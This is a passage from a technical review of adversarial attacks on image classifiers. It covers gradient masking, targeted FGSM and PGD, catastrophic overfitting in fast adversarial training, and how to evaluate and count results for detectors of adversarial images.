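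During training, the division by 100 makes the probabilities more even, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At T = 1, these logits are no longer divided by 100. A class whose logit is 104 below the largest has a probability of about exp(−104), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradients of most loss functions then round to zero as well.

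Several attacks failed for this reason. On MNIST, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But the adversarial examples had not moved further from the original images. Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack reached a randomly chosen target class on every image, with a mean ε of 0.18 on the distilled MNIST network and 0.16 on the ordinary one. For temperatures from 1 to 100, T had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the adversarial examples their L2 attack found.

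The way the software computes the loss determines whether a targeted step has a usable gradient here. If it works from the logits, the targeted gradient for a confident network is close to ∇z_y − ∇zₜ and does not vanish. If it computes the probabilities first, it may have to take the logarithm of zero, which gives an infinite loss, an undefined gradient or, in software that guards against this case, a gradient of zero. Counting the zero and undefined entries in the gradient reveals the problem.

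Dividing the logits by T before softmax restores the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner report that this would repair the L-BFGS attack. They also report that distillation still held up against FGSM after the same division, which they could not explain. Their own attacks avoid softmax altogether by minimising a loss that they build from the logits:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes other than the target. The loss falls until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, so the target only needs to rank barely first when κ = 0, and a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification.

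### Label leaking

Adversarial training can make a network resist one-step attacks without making it robust in general. One cause is label leaking, which explains why the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images classified such images more accurately (86% to 89%, depending on ε) than clean ones (77%).

They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this count, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. That was too few to notice, because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

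A targeted step towards a random or least likely class does not use the true label, and on ImageNet it removed the effect. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with the original FGSM. An alternative is to keep the untargeted formula but replace the true label with the network's own prediction, though this works less well for making training images. At ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, a network trained on such images classified 40.0% of FGSM images correctly. A network without adversarial training classified 36.7% correctly, and one trained on images from step l.l., the one-step attack towards the least likely class, classified 72.2% correctly.

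The protection is incomplete on smaller image sets. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on images perturbed towards the least likely class, and it still classified more FGSM images correctly (97.9%) than clean ones (92.6%). With only ten classes, the least likely class may be a clue to the true one, although they did not test this.

### Training on targeted steps and gradient masking

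For their main ImageNet experiment, Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with step l.l. images. They drew a new ε for every image, because networks that trained with a single ε resisted only that value. The table shows the resulting accuracy, with ε on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Attack and network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l., adversarially trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
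| Iterative least likely class, adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative least likely class, ordinary training | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The new network's accuracy on clean images was 77.6%, so one-step images barely lowered it. Against the iterative attack at ε = 16, the training raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that iterative images rarely transfer between networks, which would protect the network from attackers who cannot see its weights.

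Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network and disagreed. One-step training rewards a network for low loss on the images the step produces. A network can achieve this by resisting all small changes, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient points in a useless direction. In the second case, the step produces images that are easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

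To test the idea, they added a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the bent region. The table shows error rates at ε = 16/256, with the random step using half of the budget:

| Network | No attack | Step l.l. | Random step, then step l.l. | Two steps, no random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 after one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
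| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 after one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, step l.l. added less than five points to the ordinary error rate. Taking the random step first raised the error rate to 64.8%, though the attack still computed only one gradient. This attack also beat one that took two gradient steps, so on this network a random direction was better than the local gradient for the first step. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did better.

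Other measurements support this explanation. On the ordinary Inception v3, a single step reached on average 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the trained network. The gradient was larger in the trained network, averaging 0.17 in length, against 0.10 in the ordinary one. Images made with Inception v4, an undefended network, caused a 36.3% error rate on the trained network, while images made with the trained network's own gradients caused 26.6%. An attacker without the weights could therefore do better than one who had them and took only a single step.

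MNIST gave similar results. After training on FGSM images at ε = 0.3, one small network misclassified 3.7% of new FGSM images, 17.1% of those made with a random first step and 29.3% of those made using another network. A different network misclassified 4.3% of FGSM images and 40.6% of those made with a random first step. When the researchers trained that network with dropout on its input pixels, it misclassified 11.6% and 11.1%, so the masking had disappeared. Input dropout helped the other MNIST networks only slightly.

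Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial images made with other networks. Those networks' weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot make the images weaker. On Inception v3, this reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but iterative attacks with access to Inception v3's weights remained about as effective as before.

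### Testing for masked gradients

*Gradient masking* covers all these cases. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as any defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, whether the defender intends this or not. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that an earlier paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed for detecting it. In a network with useful gradients:

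- iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks;
- attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't;
- more steps and larger budgets raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on ε always succeeds.

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies several of these tests to its own defence and adds another, that transferred images should not fool the network more often than attacks that use the network's own weights. The trained Inception v3 fails this last test.

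If targeted FGSM fails at a large ε, that does not show that the gradient is masked, because a single step never reached the hardest target at any ε even on the undefended MNIST network. The test with no limit on ε therefore needs to use an iterative attack or count any wrong answer as a success.

Passing every test does not prove that a network is robust. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that 13 defences published after experts had issued guidelines for such tests were still found to be less robust than claimed. The paper proposes six measures for automatically detecting failures in an attack from the course of its optimisation.

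### How linear the loss really is

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear over a distance of ε. Gradient masking breaks this assumption in adversarially trained networks, and the evidence that it holds in ordinary networks is mixed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested how close networks are to linear. A network whose only non-linear operation replaces negative numbers with zero is made of many linear pieces. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the space of images and finds every point where the network passes from one piece to the next. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM images that the network misclassified.

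The line from the original image to the FGSM image crossed many boundaries between pieces. Under a strict reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, it would cross none, because both images would lie on the same piece. On one of the image sets, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction.

Many pieces don't necessarily mean that the gradient changes much, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%, so the gradient at the original image evidently describes the whole path poorly.

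Tramèr and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Even for the ordinary Inception v3, one-step and iterative perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. Among their MNIST networks, a fully connected one was closest to linear, and a single step on it reached 49% of the iterative attack's loss. On the other ordinary MNIST networks, a single step reached 17% to 25%.

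FGSM still fools most undefended networks because it only needs enough correct gradient signs for many small changes to add up, even if the gradient isn't accurate along the whole path. That part of the linear explanation still holds. The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is harder to defend, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust training made networks more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance.

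A linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack, so the size of the gradient may matter more than the curvature. Wang and Zhang found that the squared length of the gradient on CIFAR-10 test images averaged 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for one trained on iterative attacks.

### Random starts and iterative attacks

The cheapest change to targeted FGSM is the random first step. For targeted use, with r holding one normally distributed random number per pixel, Tramèr and colleagues' method becomes:

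x₁ = x + α·sign(r)

x′ = x₁ − (ε − α)·sign(∇J(x₁, t))

The two steps together move no pixel by more than ε. As before, the program clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. The attack still needs only one backward pass.

A random start does not always help. It raised the error rate on all five ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested, but on two of their undefended MNIST networks it made no difference or slightly lowered the rate. Wang and Zhang found that it weakened one-step attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks, because the noise uses up part of the perturbation budget. A random start also makes the images less likely to transfer to other networks. It is sensible to run the step with and without one. If the attack works much better with the random start, that suggests gradient masking.

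The targeted iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α·sign(∇J(xₙ, t)))

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the original x and between 0 and 1. The number of steps times α must be at least ε, or no pixel can change by the full ε. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this gives about 80 steps.

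Projected gradient descent uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn evenly from −ε to ε

Projected gradient descent is the better default for testing a defence. It starts from a random point, so a pixel may start at one end of its allowed range and need to reach the other, and the steps should add up to at least 2ε. The attacker can repeat the attack from several random points and keep the best result. The version without a random start gives the same images every time.

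More steps strengthen the attack up to a point, which differs between networks. Wang and Zhang attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on iterative attacks. Its accuracy was 57.0% under FGSM, 51.2% after seven steps, 47.6% after 20 and 47.2% after 100. On an ImageNet network with their own defence, accuracy under attacks with random target classes fell from 45.8% after ten steps to 24.5% after 100. Stopping at ten steps would have made that network look much more robust than it was. An experimenter should keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.

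Changing the loss can also strengthen the attack. The CIFAR-10 version of Wang and Zhang's defence had 63.7% accuracy against 100 untargeted steps with cross-entropy loss and 60.7% with a loss based on the gap between logits. If all gradients seem useless, an attack can estimate them from the network's outputs instead. SPSA does this by changing the image slightly in random directions and measuring how the loss changes. Papernot and colleagues recommend it for networks whose gradients do not exist or do not point in useful directions.

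### Attack suites

Researchers now usually evaluate defences by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. The best-known suite, AutoAttack (2020), needs little tuning. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) proposes a single attack that is about as strong as AutoAttack but takes less computation.

Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack's standard version are targeted. APGD-T is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and the target. Each tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, which on MNIST means all of them. APGD-T lowers this loss:

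(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the large scale of a distilled network's logits does not affect the loss. The other two attacks are untargeted APGD and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose some kinds of masking.

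AutoAttack uses targets only to find errors. The loss above rewards the target for overtaking the true class, not for beating every other class, and the suite counts any wrong answer as a success, so it measures the misclassification rate. An experimenter who needs images with a particular label should run a targeted iterative attack with cross-entropy or Carlini and Wagner's loss, and count the images that receive that label separately from other errors. *Indicators of Attack Failure* also cautions that it is unclear how much undetected failures affect the attacks in such suites.

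### The most likely wrong class in one-step training

One-step attacks are still attractive for adversarial training because iterative attacks multiply the computation it needs. Kurakin and colleagues recommended random or least likely classes as targets. Wang and Zhang argue for the most likely wrong class. They reason that a small change can seldom turn an image into something very different, so steps towards the least likely class produce weak training images. On one of their trained networks, accuracy was 55.8% under FGSM, 55.4% under steps towards the most likely wrong class and 75.5% under steps towards the least likely one.

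They trained six CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 grey levels and tested each against FGSM and a seven-step untargeted attack:

| Attack used in training | Clean images | FGSM | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most likely wrong class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
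| Most likely wrong class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Without a random start, training collapsed completely unless the attack targeted the most likely wrong class. When a random start was added, targeting that class did much better than targeting the least likely class but barely better than FGSM, at 46.8% against 46.4%. These results are a good reason not to target the least likely class when training on CIFAR-10, but the random start explains most of the improvement.

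Neither technique is reliable at larger budgets. Wang and Zhang saw severe masking again at 12 and 16 grey levels, and used two steps instead of one for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that an MNIST network trained on randomised FGSM images classified over 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step attack.

### Sudden collapse during one-step training

Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods of adversarial training, describes it as an abrupt fall to almost no robustness while accuracy on clean images stays high. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to zero within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly. An experimenter who monitors training with FGSM alone would therefore see an improvement.

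Recent papers explain the collapse in different ways. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a hidden signal that makes a network give a fixed response. On this view, the network learns to react to the pattern instead of the image, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share after the collapse.

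These accounts may all be partly right, since one concerns the weights, another the network's response to the perturbation, and the third the features the network uses. All three are compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' original point that one-step training rewards a network for weakening the attack.

The remedies vary as well. Some methods add a random start or stronger noise, and others adapt the step size to each image or penalise gradients that change direction near it. You and Lee keep the one-step attack and replace the training loss with an upper bound on it:

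L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²

Here f gives the logits, L is the cross-entropy loss for the true label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the logits, and δ is the perturbation. The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second estimates how much the perturbation raises that loss, and the third penalises any change in the logits, even one that does not cause an error with this perturbation. You and Lee report that the new loss made several existing one-step methods more robust without much extra training time, and smoothed the loss around each image.

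When targeted FGSM has a low hit rate on an adversarially trained network, it helps to find out how the network was trained, because if its makers used one-step images, the low rate may be a sign of collapse. Running a multi-step attack on a few hundred held-out images after each pass through the training data would reveal a collapse soon after it happens, and the experimenter could then return to the last weights saved before it.

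## Making test images for detectors of adversarial examples

A detector flags an input as adversarial before or alongside classification. Testing one requires attacked images, clean images for comparison and a rule for counting the results. The counting rule alone can change the detection rate by more than 20 percentage points.

### The test procedure

Most detectors give each image a score and flag the image if the score is above a threshold. On MNIST, a full test with targeted FGSM has eight steps:

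1. Train the classifier on the training images and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. Divide the test images into a tuning set and a final set.
3. Keep only the images that the classifier labels correctly.
4. Attack them at every ε and under every target rule in the plan, then save the results as 8-bit files and reload them.
5. Record whether the classifier now outputs the target, another wrong class or still the true class.
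6. Make a noisy copy of each clean image by moving every pixel up or down by ε at random, and clip it to the valid range.
7. Choose the threshold on the tuning set.
8. Run the detector on equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images from the final set.

The division in step 2 has to keep all images made from the same original image in the same set. An attack on all nine targets turns one image of a 7 into nine images that look nearly alike. If some of them are in the tuning set and others in the final set, a detector that learns from examples may partly be recognising the handwriting.

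If the detector flags the noisy copies as often as the attacked images, it is only detecting noise. A detector that flags every noisy image would catch all FGSM images at ε = 0.3, but it would also flag a grainy scan that nobody had attacked.

Clean images are enough to set the threshold, which then does not depend on any particular attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, sets the threshold on a separate set of clean images, with a target false alarm rate of 2%. Detectors that learn from attacked images need a third set for training. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that works on image features, uses 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images per attack, split evenly between training, validation and testing.

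The results should include the true positive rate, which is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images it flags. Both depend on the detector's threshold, so the results should also include the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results should list these figures separately for each ε and each target rule, because an average over ε values can hide the fact that a detector works only on the noisiest images.

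A balanced test set also makes false alarms look less important than they are in use, where attacks may be rare. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, gives the true positive rate for FGSM images at ε = 8/255 and four false positive rates. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 inputs of which 100 are attacks:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
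|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 58 | 99 |
| 5% | 86.79% | 87 | 495 |
| 10% | 95.42% | 95 | 990 |
| 15% | 97.75% | 98 | 1,485 |

If attacks make up at most 1% of inputs, more than nine in ten alarms would be false at a false positive rate of 10%. By the paper's calculation, a rate of 1% is better in that case, and 10% is better if the operator knows nothing about how common attacks are.

### Counting failed attacks

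Suppose an experimenter attacks 1,000 correctly classified digits with targeted FGSM and runs a detector on all of them:

| Classifier's answer after the attack | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 420 | 399 | 95% |
| Another wrong class | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| True class | 280 | 84 | 30% |

A paper could truthfully report a detection rate of 95% if it counts only the images classified as the target, 88.75% (639 out of 720) if it counts every misclassified image, or 72.3% (723 out of 1,000) if it also counts failed attacks.

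The choice also affects comparisons between budgets. At a smaller ε, the same attack might produce 100 hits, 100 other errors and 800 failures. If the detector still flags 95%, 80% and 30% of the three groups, its rate for all attacked images falls from 72.3% to 41.5% only because the sizes of the groups have changed. If the detector also flags about 30% of the noisy copies, it is probably reacting to the noise in the failed attacks.

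Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, report detection rates separately for successful and failed attacks. On MNIST, their detector flagged 98.15% of the successful images, 20.00% of the failed ones and 3.98% of the clean ones. They argue that flagging a failed attack is useful because it warns the operator while the attacker is still trying, whereas an alarm on a clean image is always unwelcome. They exclude failed attacks from the AUC because the correct output for them is unclear. *VoteAlign* (2026) likewise computes detection rates only on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and uses the same attacked images for every detector it compares.

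In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) include failed attacks when they evaluate their detector. Its score measures how badly an image fits the network's trained weights. On MNIST, the classifier still correctly labeled 52.5% of the images made by a ten-step attack with momentum at ε = 0.1. The detector's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94, and they report comparable results for FGSM. They point out that the AUC of about 0.99 in *Feature Squeezing* excludes failed attacks. The gap may also come partly from the larger perturbation limit in that paper, where Xu and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for FGSM.

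The safest practice is to publish the number of images and the number of alarms for each of the three outcomes, so that readers can work out whichever rate they need.

### Nine targeted images for every digit

In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that was 99.10% accurate on MNIST. They made nine targeted FGSM images from each test digit, one for every wrong class, which gave them roughly 9,000 attacked images for each target class.

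Their detectors check whether the image looks like the digit the classifier predicts. The simpler one hides a small square in the middle of the image, about 5% of the pixels, and uses a small network to fill it in from the rest. Each digit has its own network, trained only on clean images of that digit. If the classifier predicts 0, the network for 0 fills in the square, and a large squared error suggests an attack. The average error was 0.05 for clean zeros and between 0.22 and 0.41 for other digits that the attack had made the classifier label as 0.

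Yi and colleagues chose a threshold for each digit that roughly balanced missed attacks against false alarms:

| Digit the classifier names | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.63% | 8.67% |
| 1 | 96.03% | 2.11% |
| 2 | 76.01% | 16.96% |
| 7 | 86.41% | 12.35% |

The method works best for 1s, probably because people write them in fewer ways than 2s. Noise may explain some of its success. If every hidden pixel moved by 0.3, the noise alone could add about 0.09 to the squared error, enough to raise the error of a typical clean zero from 0.05 to above the threshold of 0.11. Testing noisy copies of clean images would have shown how much of the detection rate came from noise.

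The stronger detector uses ten image generators, one per digit. It searches for the input that makes the generator reproduce the image as closely as possible, and flags the image if even the best match is poor. With one threshold for all digits, it flagged 96.67% of attacked images for the digit 0 and 100% for the other nine, with false positive rates from 0% to 4.44%. Each digit was tested on only 90 attacked and 90 clean images, so a detector that misses about 3% of attacked images could still score 100%. The search takes up to 2,500 steps per image, which is far more computation than a one-step attack needs.

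The main text gives no value for ε, which makes the results hard to compare with others. The number of images implies that nearly every attack hit its target, which is surprising because Carlini and Wagner's single step reached a random target for only 42% of MNIST images. The network may have been unusually easy to push toward a chosen class, ε may have been large, or the borrowed attack code may have taken more than one step.

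### Detectors tested with untargeted FGSM

Most detector studies use the untargeted fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, state that their FGSM does not target a class. They began with a statistical test that compares a batch of suspicious images with a batch of clean ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.275, 50 attacked images were enough for the test to distinguish the batches in all 200 repetitions.

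However, the test responds to any unusual batch. Its distance measure was 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits, 0.281 for FGSM images at ε = 0.07, and 0.306 for mirrored digits with no attack applied. The test also cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial.

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh output to the classifier, an outlier class, and trained the network to put adversarial examples there. One third of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples. After training with FGSM at ε = 0.275, the network assigned 99.91% of new FGSM images made at ε = 0.28 to the outlier class, along with about 0.5% of clean images. This training lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

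Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged. It runs the network on the original image, on a copy with every pixel rounded to black or white, and on a copy smoothed over windows of 2 by 2 pixels. For each copy, it sums the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a number from 0 to 2. The larger sum is the score. On MNIST the threshold is only 0.0029, because rounding and smoothing hardly affect the predictions for clean digits.

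Xu and colleagues attacked 100 digits with untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.3 and fooled the network on 46 of them. The detector flagged every successful FGSM image in the half they kept for validation, but that was only about two dozen images. When they changed the threshold to lower the false positive rate on MNIST to 0.40%, matching a rival detector, the detection rate for successful attacks of all kinds fell from 98.15% to 78.75%.

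Adaptive noise reduction also compares an image with a simplified copy, but adjusts the simplification to the image. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, measure how varied the pixel values are. They reduce a simple image, such as a digit, to two grey levels, and give a detailed photograph six levels and some smoothing. The detector flags the image if the predicted class changes, so it needs no threshold on a score. They tested it with untargeted FGSM on 4,500 digits:

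| ε | Successful attacks | Share of these flagged | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 450 | 91.11% | 94.47% |
| 0.2 | 2,573 | 95.88% | 98.72% |
| 0.3 | 4,028 | 95.73% | 99.18% |
| 0.4 | 4,351 | 93.73% | 99.22% |

Precision, shown in the last column, rises with ε even though the number of false alarms does not fall. There were 24 false alarms at ε = 0.1 and 32 at each of the other budgets. Precision rises because the larger budgets produced more successful attacks for the detector to flag, so it depends on the attack as much as on the detector.

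A saliency map shows the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, found that even small perturbations change this map visibly. For each class, they trained a small network to compress each clean image's map to 64 numbers and rebuild it. A map that the network rebuilds badly suggests an attack. Against untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.1, excluding failed attacks, the detector's average AUC was 0.9583.

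Ko and Lim also compared the accuracy of five detectors on FGSM images from MNIST. At ε = 0.1, adaptive noise reduction reached 95.1%, their own method 92.3%, and the other three between 77.7% and 80.3%. At ε = 0.3, adaptive noise reduction reached 98.9%, their method 96.9%, and the other three between 86.8% and 93.8%. The results for every detector but their own come from an earlier benchmark, so small differences are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. Ko and Lim attacked all 70,000 MNIST images, including those used to train the classifier, but took their clean images only from the test set.

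Newer detectors do very well against FGSM. *FeatureLens* reports 97.80% accuracy and an AUC of 98.48%. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) compares five detectors on MNIST at ε = 64/256. Four of them flagged every attacked image and differed only in their false positive rates, which ranged from 1.5% to 15%. The fifth, based on z-scores, flagged 20% of the attacked images and 14% of the clean ones.

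Both papers list the attack as "FGSM". *AdvScan* (2026), which detects adversarial examples by measuring power use while the network runs, gives one FGSM formula with a sign that switches between the untargeted and targeted versions. A paper on a detector should report which version it used, because the two may not be equally easy to detect. Both add about the same amount of noise, so a detector that looks only at pixels should perform similarly on both. A detector that uses the classifier's output could behave differently, because a targeted step leads to other wrong classes and often leaves the true class ranked first. For such a detector, results on untargeted FGSM are only a rough guide to performance on targeted images.

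### Why one-step images are easy to detect

Black pixels can only get brighter, so FGSM speckles MNIST's black background evenly with a single shade of grey, which clean images lack. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, FGSM changed an average of 56% of the pixels in an MNIST image.

A simple pixel count can detect this pattern without a neural network. The outermost two rows and columns on each side of an MNIST image contain 208 pixels, nearly all of them black. If the gradient signs there split evenly between positive and negative, FGSM turns about 104 of these pixels grey, whatever the budget. A rule that flags any image with more than 20 non-black pixels in this border would catch almost every FGSM image and few clean ones. However, it would flag the noisy copies just as reliably, and it would not work on photographs.

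On photographs the traces are fainter but still measurable. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, without access to the classifier. In a clean photograph of peppers, the sharp changes were concentrated at the edges of objects. Untargeted FGSM at ε = 16/255 added fine noise almost evenly across the picture. An iterative attack with the same ε made the classifier nearly certain of a wrong label, but raised the measure less than FGSM did.

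An iterative attack can increase a pixel's value in one step and decrease it in another, so many pixels end up changed by less than ε. In *Feature Squeezing*, the average L2 length of the change to an MNIST digit was 5.9 for FGSM and 4.8 for the iterative attack, although both used the full budget. *AEGIS* (2026) found FGSM the easiest of five attack types to detect, with an AUC of 96.1% against an average of 91.8%.

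Some detectors catch one-step images less reliably than images from stronger attacks. Ko and Lim's saliency maps separated iterative images from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.9942 at ε = 0.1, better than they did for FGSM images. Feature squeezing flagged only 20.8% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet, but at least 98% of those from Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that rounding and smoothing remove small perturbations well but leave too much of FGSM's larger ones. One-step images are thus easiest to detect from noise in the pixels, but can be harder to detect than images from a stronger attack when the detector relies on the network's response.

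### When the budget, the attack or the network changes

A detector can work at one perturbation budget (ε) and fail completely at another. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method for finding hidden messages in pictures. It predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours and flags the image if the pixels deviate too much from their predictions on average. They set the threshold at the highest value among 50,000 clean training images, and no clean test image exceeded it. They made the adversarial images with projected gradient descent instead of FGSM. On an ordinary MNIST network, the detector flagged none of the attacked images at ε = 0.05, 52.9% at 0.1, 98.2% at 0.15 and all of them at 0.2.

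The detection rate also depends on the network under attack. When Schöttle and colleagues attacked the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, the same detector flagged only 4.7% of the images at ε = 0.3. They found that attacks on this network change neighbouring pixels more evenly, so each pixel stays closer to its predicted value.

Adaptive noise reduction is less affected by a change in the perturbation budget, ε. Liang and colleagues tuned it on MNIST only at ε = 0.2, and it still flagged more than 91% of successful attacks at every ε from 0.1 to 0.4. More noise does not always make detection easier, though. On ImageNet, the detection rate fell from 89.56% at ε = 1/255 to 78.90% at ε = 2/255.

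Failed attacks complicate such comparisons, because an image that escapes detection may still be classified correctly. Grosse and colleagues' outlier class caught 100% of FGSM images made on a second network at ε = 0.275, but only 55.72% at ε = 0.1. At the smaller ε, the classifier gave another 42.67% their correct labels, so only 1.61% of the images both escaped detection and caused an error.

Changing the attack usually hurts detection more. When Grosse and colleagues trained the outlier class on FGSM images alone, it flagged only 9.63% of images from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. When trained on JSMA images alone, it flagged 77.16% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and 96.6% at ε = 0.275. A detector trained only on FGSM images may learn to detect speckle across the whole image, which JSMA does not produce.

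*NCCR* (2025) found a much smaller drop in performance on MNIST. Its detector had an AUC of 0.9217 on JSMA images after training on FGSM and 0.9537 after training on JSMA. The two studies measure different things, since an AUC covers every possible threshold and the outlier class gives a single decision. A detector can rank most attacked images above clean ones and still miss them because its threshold suits another attack.

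A detector trained on FGSM images tends to work better on attacks that are similar to FGSM. The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) was trained only on FGSM images and classified other gradient-based attacks with 99.80% average accuracy. Its macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.25% on the gradient-based attacks but 84.39% on TIPIM, whose perturbations the paper describes as physical. Good results on several attacks similar to FGSM are therefore weak evidence that a detector works on attacks in general.

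Two papers from October 2026 tested detectors on attacks they weren't trained on, with varied results. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, a detector trained on projected gradient descent lost between 0.3 and 6.1 points of AUC on images from an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. *Provable Adversarial Detection* trained several detectors on fast gradient and projected gradient descent images and tested them on four other attacks. Its own method reached 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy, but one older detector scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. Another reached 88% on one of the new attacks but dropped to 51% when the images also came from a different network.

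A table with the training attacks in the rows and the test attacks in the columns is a useful way to present such results. *FeatureLens* leaves out the cells where the two attacks are the same so they don't inflate the average. The same layout works for budgets and target rules. For example, an experimenter could tune a detector on next-label targets at ε = 0.2 and test it on random targets at ε = 0.1 and 0.3.

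Some detectors that passed tests like these, including Grosse and colleagues', later failed against stronger attacks or attackers who knew about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) argues that an evaluation must include attacks made with knowledge of the detector.

### The case for FGSM test sets

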